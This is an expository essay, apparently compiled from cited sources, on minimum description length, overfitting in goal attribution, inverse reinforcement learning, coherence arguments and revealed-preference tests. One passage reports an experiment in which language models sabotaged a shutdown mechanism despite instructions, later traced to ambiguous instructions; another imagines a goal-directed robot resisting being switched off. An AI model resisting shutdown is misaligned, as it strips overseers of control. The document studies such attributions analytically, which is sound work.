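# Minimum description length and complexity penalties in explaining behaviour by goals

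## Explaining behaviour by a goal, and how such explanations overfit

The minimum description length principle is a rule for choosing between rival explanations of the same data. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) broadly defines the best explanation as the one that gives the shortest description of the data. That description includes the explanation itself, so a more complicated explanation is better only if it shortens the rest of the description by more than the length it adds. Jorma Rissanen introduced the principle in 1978, and statisticians mainly use it to decide how complicated a model a given set of measurements can support.

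We often explain behaviour by a goal. We say that a dog scratches at the door because it wants to go out, or that a chess program gives up a rook because it is trying to win. But for any behaviour, one can write down an objective that the behaviour maximises, so the fact that a goal fits is not by itself evidence that the system has it. One response is to penalise each proposed goal for its complexity. How well this penalty can separate real goals from invented ones is partly a question of statistics and partly a question of what it means to have a goal.

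### Trajectories, policies and objectives

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) gives exact definitions of three terms that recur throughout the literature: trajectory, policy and utility function. At each time step a system receives an observation and returns an action. The sequence of these pairs up to some moment is the system's trajectory, which records only what happened. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action after every possible history, including histories that never occurred. A utility function assigns a number to the trajectory at each step, and an agent with that utility function acts to make the expected total large, usually with less weight on later steps.

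*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) uses a simpler setting, in which a policy picks one action in each state and a reward function assigns each state-action pair a number between −1 and 1. The difference doesn't matter here, so "objective" refers to both utility and reward functions.

A goal attribution is the claim that a system behaves as it does because it pursues some stated objective. A trajectory alone cannot establish this, for two reasons. It is finite, so many policies agree on everything in it while differing elsewhere. Even a complete policy leaves the objective open, since different objectives can lead to the same actions. The first problem is worst when the trajectory is short. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026), which describes a system for inferring desires, beliefs and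 goals from movement, notes that the early part of a path is compatible with several hidden explanations. Its method fixes the candidates in advance (six categories of activity and 24 possible destinations), which excludes strange goals from the start.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argues that ascribing goals to a system is justified when doing so is useful for predicting its behaviour. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) build a formal measure on this idea in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. The standard is modest because a goal can be useful for prediction without corresponding to any identifiable part inside the system. But it requires more than a match with past behaviour, since a goal that matches may still be useless for predicting what the system will do next.

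Safety decisions about AI systems can depend on what a model is trying to do. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list four things that can produce the same surface behaviour in a language model: following an ambiguous instruction, playing a role, applying a heuristic that training rewarded (such as "finish the task"), and pursuing a genuine internal goal. Their examples include an experiment in which models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism even though the prompt told them to allow shutdown. A later investigation traced much of this apparent self-preservation to ambiguity in the instructions and the incentive to complete the task. According to Gupta and colleagues, the original experiment had not compared the self-preservation explanation, which fitted the behaviour well enough, with more ordinary explanations that also fitted.

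### Fitting too well

In statistics, a model overfits when it matches the accidents of the data at hand and so predicts new data badly. *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* (Grünwald, 2004) uses the standard illustration of drawing a curve through points on a graph. Suppose ten points lie roughly along a gentle bend, with some measurement error in each height. A straight line misses the bend. A ninth-degree polynomial can pass through all ten points exactly, but it does so by swinging up and down between them, and new points from the same source tend to lie far from it. A third-degree polynomial that passes near the points, hitting few of them exactly, usually predicts much better.

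The exact curve fails because a ninth-degree polynomial can be found to pass through any ten points at those horizontal positions, whatever their heights, so its fit gives no information about these particular heights. Third-degree polynomials are a smaller family, and most sets of ten points lie far from all of them, so a close fit is informative about the data.

Grünwald and Roos describe this overfitting for probabilistic explanations in general. If a family of hypotheses is judged by its best-fitting member, adding members can never worsen its score. A large enough family contains, for every possible data set, a member that gives that data set probability 1. The family then fits all data perfectly, so its fit is useless as a guide. Their remedy is to represent the whole family by one probability distribution over all the data sets that might have occurred. Because the probabilities in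 one distribution sum to 1, giving high probability to some data sets leaves less for the others.

Without restrictions, the family of possible objectives is as permissive as the family of ninth-degree polynomials. Choosing the member that best fits a record of behaviour gives an objective constructed to make that behaviour optimal. We call this a tailor-made objective.

### Counting in bits

The minimum description length principle penalises an explanation for its complexity, which it measures in bits. Suppose a sender has seen some data and a receiver has not. They agree on a code, a table that gives every possible message its own string of 0s and 1s, called a codeword. A message's code length is the number of bits in its codeword. The relevant codes are prefix codes, in which no codeword is the beginning of another, so the receiver always knows where each one ends. For example, the codewords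 0, 10 and 11 form a prefix code for three messages *a*, *b* and *c*.

Short codewords are scarce. Once 0 is a codeword, every other codeword has to begin with 1, and half of all possible strings have gone. A codeword of two bits uses up a quarter of them, and one of *L* bits uses up a share of 2^−*L*. The shares cannot add up to more than 1, a fact known as the Kraft inequality. Probabilities obey the same restriction, which is why the two are interchangeable. Give an event of probability *P* a share *P* of the available strings, and its code length *L* satisfies 2^−*L* = *P*, or

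*L* = −log2 *P*.

An event of probability 1/2 takes 1 bit to encode, one of probability 1/8 takes 3 bits, and one of probability 1/1000 takes just under 10. A certain event takes no bits, since the receiver already knows it will happen. When events are independent, their probabilities multiply, so their code lengths add. If events occur with the probabilities the code assumes, no other code has a shorter average length. Actual codewords contain a whole number of bits, but rounding adds at most one bit to a long sequence coded as a single message, and Grünwald ignores the difference, as is usual.

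A code can shorten only a small fraction of sequences by many bits. There are 2^*n* binary sequences of length *n*. To shorten one by more than *k* bits, a code must describe it in at most *n* − *k* − 1 bits. There are 2 + 4 + 8 + … + 2^(*n*−*k*−1) descriptions that short, which is less than 2^(*n*−*k*), and each can describe only one sequence. So any code shortens fewer than one in 2^*k* of these sequences by more than *k* bits. For *k* = 10 that is fewer than one in a thousand, and for *k* = 20 fewer than one in a million.

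Someone who saves more than 20 bits on a sequence has very probably found some regularity in it, because the chance of saving that much on a sequence of fair coin tosses is below one in a million. Grünwald compares three sequences of 10,000 bits. The first repeats 0001 throughout, and a one-line program can print it. The second comes from tosses of a fair coin, and the shortest program for it is almost certainly an instruction to print the sequence, followed by the sequence itself. The third has about four times as many 0s as 1s, in no particular order. A code can use this statistical regularity to shorten the sequence to some fraction of its length, even though the positions of the 1s are unpredictable.

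All this assumes that sender and receiver fixed the code before anyone saw the data. Otherwise the message length doesn't measure simplicity, because one can look at any sequence and then write a code that gives it the codeword 1. The message is then only one bit long, but the receiver needs the new code table to read it, and the table contains the whole sequence. Tailoring an objective to behaviour that has already been observed does the same thing.

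### The mouse and the cheese

The following hypothetical example adapts the mouse that MacDermott and colleagues use to illustrate their measure. A mouse stands in the middle of a short corridor. On each trial, a piece of cheese lies to its left or right with equal probability, and the mouse moves one way or the other. Over 100 trials, it goes to the cheese 80 times and away from it 20 times. The 20 misses follow no evident pattern.

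MacDermott and colleagues specify their mouse's policy, which is to go towards the cheese with probability 0.8, but here we have only a trajectory. A mouse with their policy might have scored 77 or 84 on another run, and a mouse with a quite different policy might have scored 80.

The sender and receiver both know where the cheese was on every trial, so the sender has to convey only what the mouse did. This follows Orseau and colleagues, who ask how probable a system's actions are given its observations. The mouse did not place the cheese, so the cheese's location should not count for or against an explanation of the mouse's behaviour. The receiver can use that location to translate "left or right" into "towards or away" and back, so the two descriptions carry the same information. Either way, the record is a string of 100 binary symbols, one of 2^100 (about 10^30) that the mouse could have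 produced.

Consider three explanations of it.

- The mouse moves at random. It has no goal that bears on these trials, and on each one it is as likely to go left as right, wherever the cheese is.
- The mouse wants the cheese and sometimes errs. Its objective gives +1 for obtaining the cheese and −1 otherwise, and on each trial it takes the better action with some fixed probability and the worse one the rest of the time. Orseau and colleagues model imperfect agents in this way.
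- The mouse wants to make exactly the 100 moves it made. Its objective is a list (left on trial 1, left on trial 2, right on trial 3, and so on to the end) and pays 1 for each move that agrees with the list.

The list fits better than the cheese explanation because it accounts for every move, including the 20 that the cheese explanation treats as errors. But hardly anyone would believe it, for the same reasons that count against the ninth-degree polynomial. Whoever wrote the list copied it from the record, so if the mouse had done something else on trial 37, that entry would have been different and the fit would have been just as good. The same method produces a perfectly fitting objective for each of the 10^30 possible records, including those of a mouse that avoids cheese and a mouse that moves at random. The list also has no entry for trial 101, and it would still fit the first 100 trials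 perfectly with either "left" or "right" added.

A mouse could want to make 100 particular moves, perhaps because somebody trained it to. If a trainer had sealed the list of moves in an envelope before the first trial, and the mouse had then matched all 100, the list would be an excellent explanation and the cheese a poor one, since a mouse moving at random would match the list with probability 2^−100. A list written down after watching the mouse could describe the same goal in the same words, but it would not have this support because it did not exist before the data. Codes must also be fixed before the data are seen.

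For mice, one could perhaps dismiss the list as far-fetched, but that judgement relies on much that people already know about animals. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) observes that feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating are reasonable guesses at an animal's motives in most situations, and that nothing comparable is available for language models. An observer facing an unfamiliar system has no such set of likely goals, and intuitions about what is far-fetched may mislead if they were learned from animals.

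Intuition is also no help with intermediate cases. Suppose that trials 12, 31 and 58 are among the twenty misses. "It wants the cheese, except on trials 12, 31 and 58, when it wants to avoid it" predicts those three misses correctly, so it fits better than the plain cheese explanation. With all twenty misses listed as exceptions, the fit is perfect, and the explanation predicts the same 100 moves as the list. The explanation becomes absurd at some point as exceptions are added, but we can't tell by intuition where that point is, or how much one more exception must improve the fit to be justified. Exceptions that follow a rule are different. If the misses had fallen on every fifth trial, "except on every fifth trial, when it is full" would have covered all twenty in a few words, and might well have been right.

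Even the plain cheese explanation is ambiguous. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any piece of cheese, or an end to its hunger. None of these goals sounds far-fetched, and all three call for the same moves in the corridor, so we can't tell from the 100 trials which is correct.

Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simpler hypothesis, is not enough to choose between the two explanations of the mouse's behaviour. Roos points out in *Minimum Description Length Principle* that the razor chooses only among hypotheses that are compatible with the evidence, and does not account for how compatible each one is. The cheese explanation is shorter than the list of moves but fits worse, so we have to weigh simplicity and fit together. Code length measures both in bits, by adding the bits needed to state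 the goal to those needed to state the moves once the receiver knows the goal.

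## Why every behaviour is optimal for some objective

The mouse's list of moves is an example of a construction that works for any system. A policy is optimal for an objective if no other policy earns a larger expected total. We can write an objective that makes any policy optimal, provided the policy always picks a definite action.

### Three constructions

Let *π* be a policy that picks the action *π*(*h*) after each history *h*. Define an objective that pays, at each step,

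*U*(*h*, *a*) = 1 if *a* = *π*(*h*), and 0 otherwise.

No policy can earn more than 1 at a step, and *π* earns 1 at every step, so *π* is optimal whether or not later steps are discounted. Any policy that departs from *π* on a history it might reach earns less.

This proof assumes that all runs last equally long. Suppose that *π* walks off a cliff at step 3, which ends the run with a total reward of 3. A policy that stops at the edge gets no reward for step 3, but it can still get 1 for each later step on which it does what *π* would do there, so its total may exceed 3. An objective that gives no reward after the first departure from *π* fixes this. The policy that stops at the edge then ends with 2, and 3 is again the largest possible total.

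An objective can also score a whole history at once, giving 1 if every action is the one *π* would have taken and 0 otherwise. *π* produces such a history in any environment, so it always gets the maximum score. The mouse's list, which starts from a trajectory rather than a policy, can be scored move by move or as a whole. A mouse that matched 99 of its 100 listed moves would score 99 if each move counted separately, and 0 if only the complete list counted. Both versions give the same record the highest score but score partial matches differently, so we can't tell from the best record alone which version is right.

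A constant objective gives the same reward at every step, whatever happens. If that reward is 0, every policy gets a total reward of 0, so every policy is optimal. Any other constant also makes every policy optimal if all runs have the same length. If run lengths vary, a reward of 1 per step gives a higher total to policies that keep the run going.

Policies that randomise are harder to make optimal. The expected score of such a policy is an average over the histories it might produce, so it equals the maximum only if every one of those histories reaches the maximum. The mouse that MacDermott and colleagues describe, which goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8, could produce any of the 2^100 records. An objective that scores those records makes this policy optimal only if it gives all of them the same score, even though each single record has a tailor-made objective.

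### What "unfalsifiable" describes

A claim is unfalsifiable if no possible observation would count against it. "The mouse pursues the constant objective" is unfalsifiable because all 2^100 records are optimal for that objective. We could add that the mouse breaks ties by tossing a fair coin, which amounts to saying that it moves at random, but the predictions would then come entirely from the coin toss and not from the objective.

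By contrast, exactly one of the 2^100 records is optimal for the list, so a single wrong move would refute the claim that the mouse maximises it. The problem is that somebody copied the list from the record. Every record has such a list, so no record could refute the claim that the mouse maximises some list or other. Moving from one claim to the other is the Texas sharpshooter fallacy, named after a man who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the hole.

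Fixing one of these faults may not fix the other. We can exclude constant objectives by requiring that an objective favour the observed behaviour over the alternatives, but this doesn't exclude tailor-made objectives, which meet the requirement better than any others could.

### Ng and Russell's condition

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring an objective from observed behaviour. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterises all the reward functions for which a given policy *π* is optimal. In the paper's setting, a system moves among finitely many states, each action leads to the possible next states with known probabilities, and the reward *R*(*s*) depends only on the state *s*. The value *V*(*s*) is the expected total reward from *s* onwards if the system follows *π*, where each further step multiplies the reward by a discount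 factor *γ* between 0 and 1.

Taking action *a* in state *s* and following *π* afterwards is worth

*R*(*s*) + *γ* × (the average of *V* over the states that *a* may lead to).

The policy is optimal exactly when no action, in any state, is worth more than the one *π* picks. *R*(*s*) is the same for all actions in *s*, and so is *γ*, so both drop out of the comparison. As Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives from the standard equations for optimal behaviour, what remains is

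(average *V* after *π*'s action) ≥ (average *V* after *a*), for every state and every action *a*.

Each value is a weighted sum of rewards, and *π* determines the weights. The condition is therefore a set of linear inequalities on the rewards.

For the mouse, we can use three states: the middle of the corridor, the end with the cheese, and the empty end. Both ends lead back to the middle for the next trial, so their values differ only by their own rewards. A mouse that always went to the cheese would behave optimally exactly when

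*R*(cheese) ≥ *R*(empty).

The reward for the middle can be anything. Rewards of 1 for the cheese and −1 for the empty end satisfy the condition, and so do −3 and −4, which make the mouse dislike both ends. A reward of zero everywhere also satisfies it, for any policy in any environment, because every inequality becomes 0 ≥ 0. Ng and Russell call this problem of having many solutions "degeneracy" and treat it as a key issue in all their methods.

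Their main fix is to choose, among the rewards that satisfy the condition, one that separates the observed policy from other policies as widely as possible. For each state, they calculate the gap between the average value after *π*'s action and the average value after the best alternative, then add up the gaps. The zero reward has no gaps, so it loses to any reward that has one. Multiplying every reward by ten also multiplies every gap by ten, so this rule alone would favour enormous rewards. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) list two remedies, a cap on the size of each reward and a penalty, with adjustable weight *λ*, on the overall size of the rewards. The penalty pushes rewards towards zero wherever they don't help widen the gaps.

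With a cap of 1, the method looks for the mouse's rewards that maximise

*R*(cheese) − *R*(empty) − *λ* × (the sum of the three rewards, ignoring signs).

If *λ* is below 1, the answer is a reward of 1 for the cheese, −1 for the empty end and 0 for the middle, which is the same objective as in the plain cheese explanation. If *λ* is above 1, each unit of reward adds more to the penalty than to the gap, so the answer is again the zero reward.

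The method appears to succeed here only because we gave it a mouse that never misses. The mouse in the example sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the empty end from the same state. If both choices were optimal, neither end can be better than the other, so *R*(cheese) = *R*(empty), which leaves only rewards under which the mouse doesn't care about cheese.

One way around this is to assume the mouse can make errors, which means inferring the reward together with a planner, the rule that turns a reward into actions. The other is to number the trials, so that "the cheese end on trial 37" and "the cheese end on trial 38" become different states with separate rewards. The inequalities then require only that, on each trial, the end the mouse visited is at least as rewarding as the other end. The gap is widest when every visited end has a reward of 1 and every unvisited end has a reward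 of −1, which reproduces the tailor-made list.

The penalty does not prevent this. Written out over 100 trials, the list and the cheese objective each use 200 rewards of size 1, so both receive a penalty of 200*λ*. Yet we can state the cheese objective in a short sentence, whereas the list needs an entry for every trial. The penalty doesn't capture this difference because it measures how large the rewards are, not how many bits it takes to specify them.

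Amin, Jiang and Singh later looked for more data too, by studying a version of the problem in which a machine acts for a person in one task after another, and the person demonstrates the right behaviour whenever the machine's choice surprises them. Rewards that fitted the earlier tasks may fail to fit the new one. A list of moves in a corridor doesn't cover the next task, so it can't be everything the person wants.

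### Shah's argument

The same constructions appeared in AI safety, in an argument about what consistency implies. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if someone's preferences between gambles satisfy a few conditions, their choices maximise the expected value of some utility function. The usual case for the conditions is that a person who violates them will agree to a series of trades certain to leave them worse off. Results of this kind are called coherence arguments.

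Some writers concluded that a very capable AI system would be goal-directed. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, explains this as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. These writers reasoned that a very capable system would leave no inconsistency for anyone to exploit, so it would maximise a utility function and therefore pursue a goal.

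Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objects to the final step. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* restates his argument in roughly this form:

1. Every behaviour maximises some utility function.
2. Some behaviour is not goal-directed.
3. So a system can maximise a utility function without being goal-directed.

The constructions above prove premise 1. Premise 2 rests on examples, the best known of which is a robot that merely twitches. A robot that wanted to twitch as much as possible would have a reason to guard its power supply and to stop people from switching it off. The merely twitching robot might be a random number generator attached to some motors. It guards nothing, and if it breaks down, the utility function that fits its behaviour assigns high utility to a breakdown at that moment.

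The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise, and the only candidate is premise 2. A critic could dispute that premise because Shah relies on intuition instead of defining "goal-directed". But a critic who calls the twitching robot goal-directed must also call bottle caps goal-directed, and the term then no longer distinguishes the systems we should worry about.

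Shah thinks people are likely to build capable AI systems that have goals. He argues that this is a prediction about what people will build, and that a theorem about consistent choice can't replace the evidence for it.

### Fixing the outcomes first

Defenders of coherence arguments object that the construction lets the utility function refer to the behaviour itself. If we fix what counts as an outcome without looking at the behaviour, coherence does rule out some behaviour. Suppose a man prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea, and will pay a penny each time to swap a drink for one he prefers. He starts with tea, swaps it for cocoa, swaps that for coffee, and swaps that for tea, which leaves him with his original drink and three pennies fewer. No utility function over drinks fits his choices, since tea would need a higher value than coffee, coffee a higher value than cocoa,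 and cocoa a higher value than tea. There are eight ways to choose one drink from each of the three pairs, and two of them are circular, so assuming that he ranks the drinks excludes a quarter of the possibilities.

If we treat whole histories as outcomes, every behaviour is optimal for some objective. If a man starts with tea, makes three swaps and ends with tea, we can assign 1 to that history and 0 to all others, which makes his behaviour optimal. We can call his swaps a mistake only if we count the tea he started with and the tea he ended with as the same outcome. Economists' revealed-preference tests also depend on decisions about which outcomes to count as the same.

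Shah answers that such a restriction is a further premise. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem takes a set of outcomes as given without specifying what they are, so anyone who applies it to an AI system needs a reason to think that the system ranks states of the world and not its own sequences of acts. One possible reason is that developers often train systems by rewarding results, which plausibly favours systems that care about results. The two sides are now close, and they mostly disagree about whether the restriction can be left unstated. Grace argues that coherence arguments imply a force towards goal-directed behaviour, which is compatible with Shah's claim that they don't strictly imply the behaviour.

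*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's argument and responds by considering how long a description of the robot's utility function would be. The function gives 1 to whatever the robot brings about and 0 to everything else. That sounds short only because "whatever" hides the details, which would take a very long description to write out. Nobody can use the function to predict the next twitch without already knowing what the robot will do. In the comment's thought experiment, we send someone a program that predicts the robot. A program that prints "twitch" over and over predicts just as well as one that models the world and searches for the action with the highest utility, and it is shorter. On this view, a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts it does so by treating it as maximising some utility function.

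The comment also offers a looser test, under which a system seems goal-directed to someone if they can predict it best by treating it as a maximiser. Shah objects that many people without technical training can best predict a laptop by assuming that it wants something. They would be wrong to conclude that the laptop might take over the world. This objection counts against the looser test because the result depends on what the observer knows. Program length is less vulnerable, since the observer affects it only by choosing the programming language.

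### The charge of vacuity in philosophy

Philosophers have made a similar complaint about the claim that people, or at least rational people, always maximise utility. In *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics*, the economist Murray Rothbard makes the claim about everyone, saying we can deduce from a man's action that he acted to satisfy his most highly valued desires. If the action is the only evidence for the desire, no action could show the deduction to be wrong.

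In *Rationality and the structure of the self* (2013), the philosopher Adrian Piper criticises Humeans, who explain action by beliefs and desires and put no limits on what a person may ultimately want. If anything can be a final end, then any behaviour can be a way of pursuing one, and utility theory fits all behaviour without telling us anything about it. Piper argues at length that a version of utility theory with universal scope is either vacuous in this way or inconsistent.

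The inconsistency arises for someone who treats maximising utility as an end that people actually adopt. Such an end has drawbacks, so a person could compare it with other ends and might give it up. But if everyone always maximises utility, nobody could give it up. Piper concludes that maximising utility would then have to be both open to comparison with other ends and exempt from it.

One defence of the universal claim is that a rational person puts all their ends into a coherent order, which someone could fail to do. A gambling addict who gives up everything else for a tiny chance of winning the lottery seems to be an example. Piper replies that when people act against the order they settled on, a theorist who infers preferences from behaviour will take the act as proof that they have reordered their ends.

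Identifying utility with a felt state such as happiness or pleasure seems to make the theory testable, because people often do things that make them miserable. Piper thinks that, on a common-sense view, happiness may be only a side effect of getting something one wanted for other reasons. If misery counts as a counterexample, the theory is no longer true of everyone, and its defenders have sometimes responded by adding unconscious desires. They can then say that a man who ruins his own career was satisfying a hidden wish to fail. Piper points out that there are no firm constraints on when we may invoke such a wish or on what it must be, so one is available for every self-defeating act. The unconscious wish has the same role as an entry of "away" for trial 12 in the mouse's list.

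We could try to avoid relying on mental states that nobody can inspect by defining preference by choice alone. Against this, Piper draws on the economist Amartya Sen's objection that choices can reveal a preference only if there is something inside the chooser to reveal. A person may also choose so as to conceal what they want. The choice then serves a hidden preference, and we are again guessing at motives with nothing to constrain our guesses.

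Piper argues that consistency conditions of the kind Frank Ramsey proposed in the 1920s don't help either, because no behaviour could violate them. The conditions apply to a person's preferences at one moment, but we observe choices one after another. If someone takes tea over coffee, coffee over cocoa and then cocoa over tea, we can always suppose that they changed their mind before the third choice. This is the history-based utility function in another form, since a preference that may change at every step can fit any sequence of choices.

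Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, also rejects the definition of preference by choice but draws a less sceptical lesson. He takes a preference to be a person's overall comparative evaluation of the alternatives, and the theory of rational choice to be a refined version of how we ordinarily explain what people do. If preferences are judgements, we can learn about them from other sources, including what people say, and a claim about someone's preferences can be false even though it fits their choices. This helps more with people than with mice, because behaviour is our only evidence about mice.

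Piper objects to the scope of utility theory. She allows that it may apply well to financial investments, lottery tickets and insurance, where it is fairly clear in advance what people are after. But she demands that its defenders exclude some final ends, so that some behaviour fails to maximise utility. She does not try to say which ends they should exclude.

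## How much behaviour a theory of choice rules out

Piper asks defenders of utility theory to exclude some behaviour, and economists and psychologists have tried to measure how much a theory excludes. A theory's flexibility is the share of possible data sets it could have fitted. The theory that the mouse is following some list of moves could have fitted all 2^100 possible records, so its flexibility is 1. Suppose instead that we had predicted, before the first trial, that the mouse would reach the cheese at least 70 times in 100. Only about one possible record in 25,000 fits that prediction, and the mouse's record of 80 successes is one of them.

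The more flexible a theory is, the less a fit can support it. If a system behaves at random, so that every data set is equally likely, the probability that its data will fit the theory equals the theory's flexibility, *f*. A fit is therefore at most 1/*f* times as probable if the theory is true as it is by chance. This maximum is about 25,000 for the prediction of 70 successes. For a theory that could have fitted 98% of the possible data sets, it is only 1.02, so a fit is almost no reason to believe the theory.

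The psychologists Roberts and Pashler (2000), in *How persuasive is a good fit?*, complain that theories with adjustable parameters often gain credence just by fitting data closely. They think a reader also needs to know how much the theory cannot fit, how firmly the data rule that out, and how likely other outcomes were. A mouse that finds the cheese on four trials out of five has the same success rate as ours, but about 19% of randomly moving mice would do at least as well, so five trials hardly rule out chance. A theory of motion that excludes only stones falling upwards excludes many conceivable data sets, but nobody expected to see any of them.

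Roberts and Pashler knew of no lasting theory whose early support came from good fits alone. Rodgers and Rowe offered six counterexamples, three of them from outside psychology, including Kepler's work. In *Reply to Rodgers and Rowe (2002)*, Roberts and Pashler answer that in the three cases from outside psychology it was clear how the theory constrained the outcomes, so anyone could see that the data might have contradicted it. They find flaws in the three psychological examples.

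### What purchases reveal

Economists can test whether a shopper maximises any utility function by using revealed preference, which means inferring what she prefers from what she buys. If she buys one bundle of goods when another cost no more, she reveals a preference for the first. If the other bundle cost less, the preference is strict, because she could have had it and kept some money. The generalised axiom of revealed preference forbids these preferences from forming a cycle that contains a strict one.

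Two purchases are enough to violate it. Suppose that an apple costs £1 and a loaf £2 on Monday, that the prices are swapped on Tuesday, and that a shopper spends £10 each day. She buys 2 apples and 4 loaves on Monday, and 4 apples and 2 loaves on Tuesday. Tuesday's bundle would have cost £8 on Monday, so on Monday she reveals a strict preference for Monday's bundle. But Monday's bundle would also have cost £8 on Tuesday, so on Tuesday she reveals the opposite preference. If she had instead bought 4 apples and 3 loaves on Monday, and 3 apples and 4 loaves on Tuesday, there would be no conflict, because each bundle would have cost £11 on the other day, more than she had to spend.

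The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite list of purchases satisfies this axiom exactly when there is a utility function that rises with the amount of each good and for which every purchase gave the highest utility affordable at the time. Without the requirement that utility rise, a constant function would fit any list of purchases.

Afriat's proof constructs the utility function from the prices and purchases. For the consistent shopper, one function that works is

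*U* = the smaller of (apples + 2 × loaves) and (2 × apples + loaves).

Both of her bundles score 10. With £10 on Monday, she can afford only bundles for which apples + 2 × loaves is at most 10, so none of them scores higher. The same argument applies to Tuesday with the other expression.

This objective is tailor-made, since its numbers are the prices she faced. Yet no objective can be tailored to the inconsistent shopper, because the function may depend only on the amounts of apples and bread. If it could also depend on the day or on the options available, some function would fit her too.

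### Tests that nobody can fail

The axiom can exclude much less than this example suggests. Two purchases conflict only if the shopper could have afforded each bundle on the other occasion. If prices stay the same and she spends £10 on Monday and £20 on Tuesday, she could not have afforded Tuesday's bundle on Monday, so the two purchases cannot conflict, whatever she buys.

On a graph of apples against loaves, the bundles that use up a budget form a straight line. If two such lines don't cross, no pair of purchases can violate the axiom. The same holds for any number of budgets if each line lies wholly beyond the last, because every revealed preference then favours a bundle from a larger budget over one from a smaller budget, and such preferences cannot form a cycle. Household records can easily look like this, since total spending may grow for years while relative prices barely move, so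 passing the test on such records is no evidence that a household maximises anything.

Even when the budget lines cross, few choices may violate the axiom. In the example with apples and bread, the shopper violates it only if she spends less than a third of her money on apples on Monday and less than a third on bread on Tuesday. If she picks a point on each line at random, with all points equally likely, this happens with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. The axiom therefore allows 8/9 of the possible pairs of purchases.

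In 1987 Stephen Bronars did this kind of calculation by simulation. He gave imaginary shoppers the real budgets and prices, had them choose at random, and counted how many violated the axiom. The proportion who violate it is the test's power against random choice. This is 1/9 in the example of apples and bread, and zero when the budget lines don't cross.

Reinhard Selten proposed in 1991 that a theory's score should be its hit rate, the proportion of observations that agree with it, minus the share of possible outcomes that it allows. If every shopper in a sample passed the apples-and-bread test, the theory would score 1 − 8/9 = 1/9. A theory that allows every outcome scores zero, even though every observation agrees with it. Shoppers who choose at random also give a score of zero on average. A negative score means that people's choices agree with the theory less often than random choices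 would.

In *How Demanding Is the Revealed Preference Approach to Demand?*, Beatty and Crawford (2011) apply Selten's measure to household purchases from a large, nationally representative survey that followed Spanish consumers over time. They observe that when data satisfy the axiom, it is hard to tell whether economic theory has succeeded or the test was so easy that almost anything would have passed. They conclude that correcting for how easy the test is can radically change one's view of how well the theory performs. For example, if 90% of households satisfied the axiom, that would look like a success, but if 85% of random choosers with the same budgets also satisfied it, the score would be only 0.05.

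### Close misses

Selten's measure counts only exact agreement, so it works poorly for theories that are formulas with a few adjustable parameters. Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, explains that the predictions of such a formula take up none of the volume of the space of possible data, much as a curve takes up none of the area of a square. Selten's measure therefore scores every such formula as if it ruled out everything, even if it can come very close to any data set.

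Fudenberg, Gao and Liang, in *How Flexible Is That Functional Form?* (2026), measure how closely a theory can approximate data. Their first example is artificial. A data set consists of two numbers between 0 and 1, so the possible data sets form a square. One model requires the second number to be larger than the first. Another divides the square into a fine chequerboard and allows every other cell. Each model allows half of the square, so Selten's share is the same for both. But every point in the square is close to a cell that the chequerboard model allows, while many points are far from the half that the other model allows.

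Their measure, restrictiveness, is

The ratio *r* is the average error of the model's best fits to random data sets, divided by the average error of a baseline rule on the same data sets.

A model with *r* = 0 can fit any data, and one with *r* = 1 fits random data no better than the baseline. When the baseline is the centre of the square, *r* is about 0.30 for the model that orders the two numbers and about 0.02 for the chequerboard.

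They then apply it to theories of risky choice. In an earlier experiment, 179 people stated their certainty equivalents for 25 lotteries, each with two possible prizes. A certainty equivalent is the sure sum that someone values as much as the lottery. The baseline rule predicts that people value a lottery at its average payout.

Prospect theory allows people to distort both money and probabilities. In the version that Fudenberg and colleagues test, a prize of *z* has value *z*^*α*, and the larger prize, which has probability *p*, gets the weight

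*w*(*p*) = *δp*^*γ* / (*δp*^*γ* + (1 − *p*)^*γ*).

The remaining weight goes to the smaller prize, and the certainty equivalent is the amount of money whose value equals the weighted average of the prizes' values. Setting *α*, *γ* and *δ* to 1 gives the baseline. In disappointment aversion, a rival theory with two parameters, people especially dislike outcomes worse than the lottery's certainty equivalent.

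To measure restrictiveness, Fudenberg and colleagues generated 1,000 random sets of certainty equivalents. Each certainty equivalent had to lie between the lottery's two prizes and had to rise if either prize or the chance of the larger one rose. They also measured completeness, which is the share of the achievable improvement over the baseline that a theory delivers when predicting real answers held back from the fitting.

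Prospect theory had a completeness of 0.95, but its restrictiveness was only 0.28, so on average it would also have removed 72% of the baseline's error on random answers that obeyed the two rules. Much of its success on real people therefore comes from its flexibility. Disappointment aversion was more restrictive, at 0.47, but its completeness was only 0.27. It rules out more behaviour than prospect theory does, including much of what people actually do.

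Counting parameters would not have revealed how restrictive each theory is. Versions of prospect theory and the disappointment model with one to three parameters ranged in restrictiveness from 0.28 to 0.92. Prospect theory with one free parameter, *γ*, which controls how strongly people distort probabilities, was both more restrictive and more complete than the two-parameter disappointment model. A one-parameter model of how people play unfamiliar games was more restrictive still, at 0.970, with a completeness of 0.727.

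### Which data sets count as possible?

All these measures depend on which data sets count as possible and how much weight each one gets. In the example with apples and bread, a conflict requires the shopper to spend less than a third of her money on the cheaper good each day. If we assume nobody would do this, the test's power falls from 1/9 to zero. With the same axiom and budgets, its power approaches 1 if we instead give most of the weight to shoppers who buy almost only the more expensive good.

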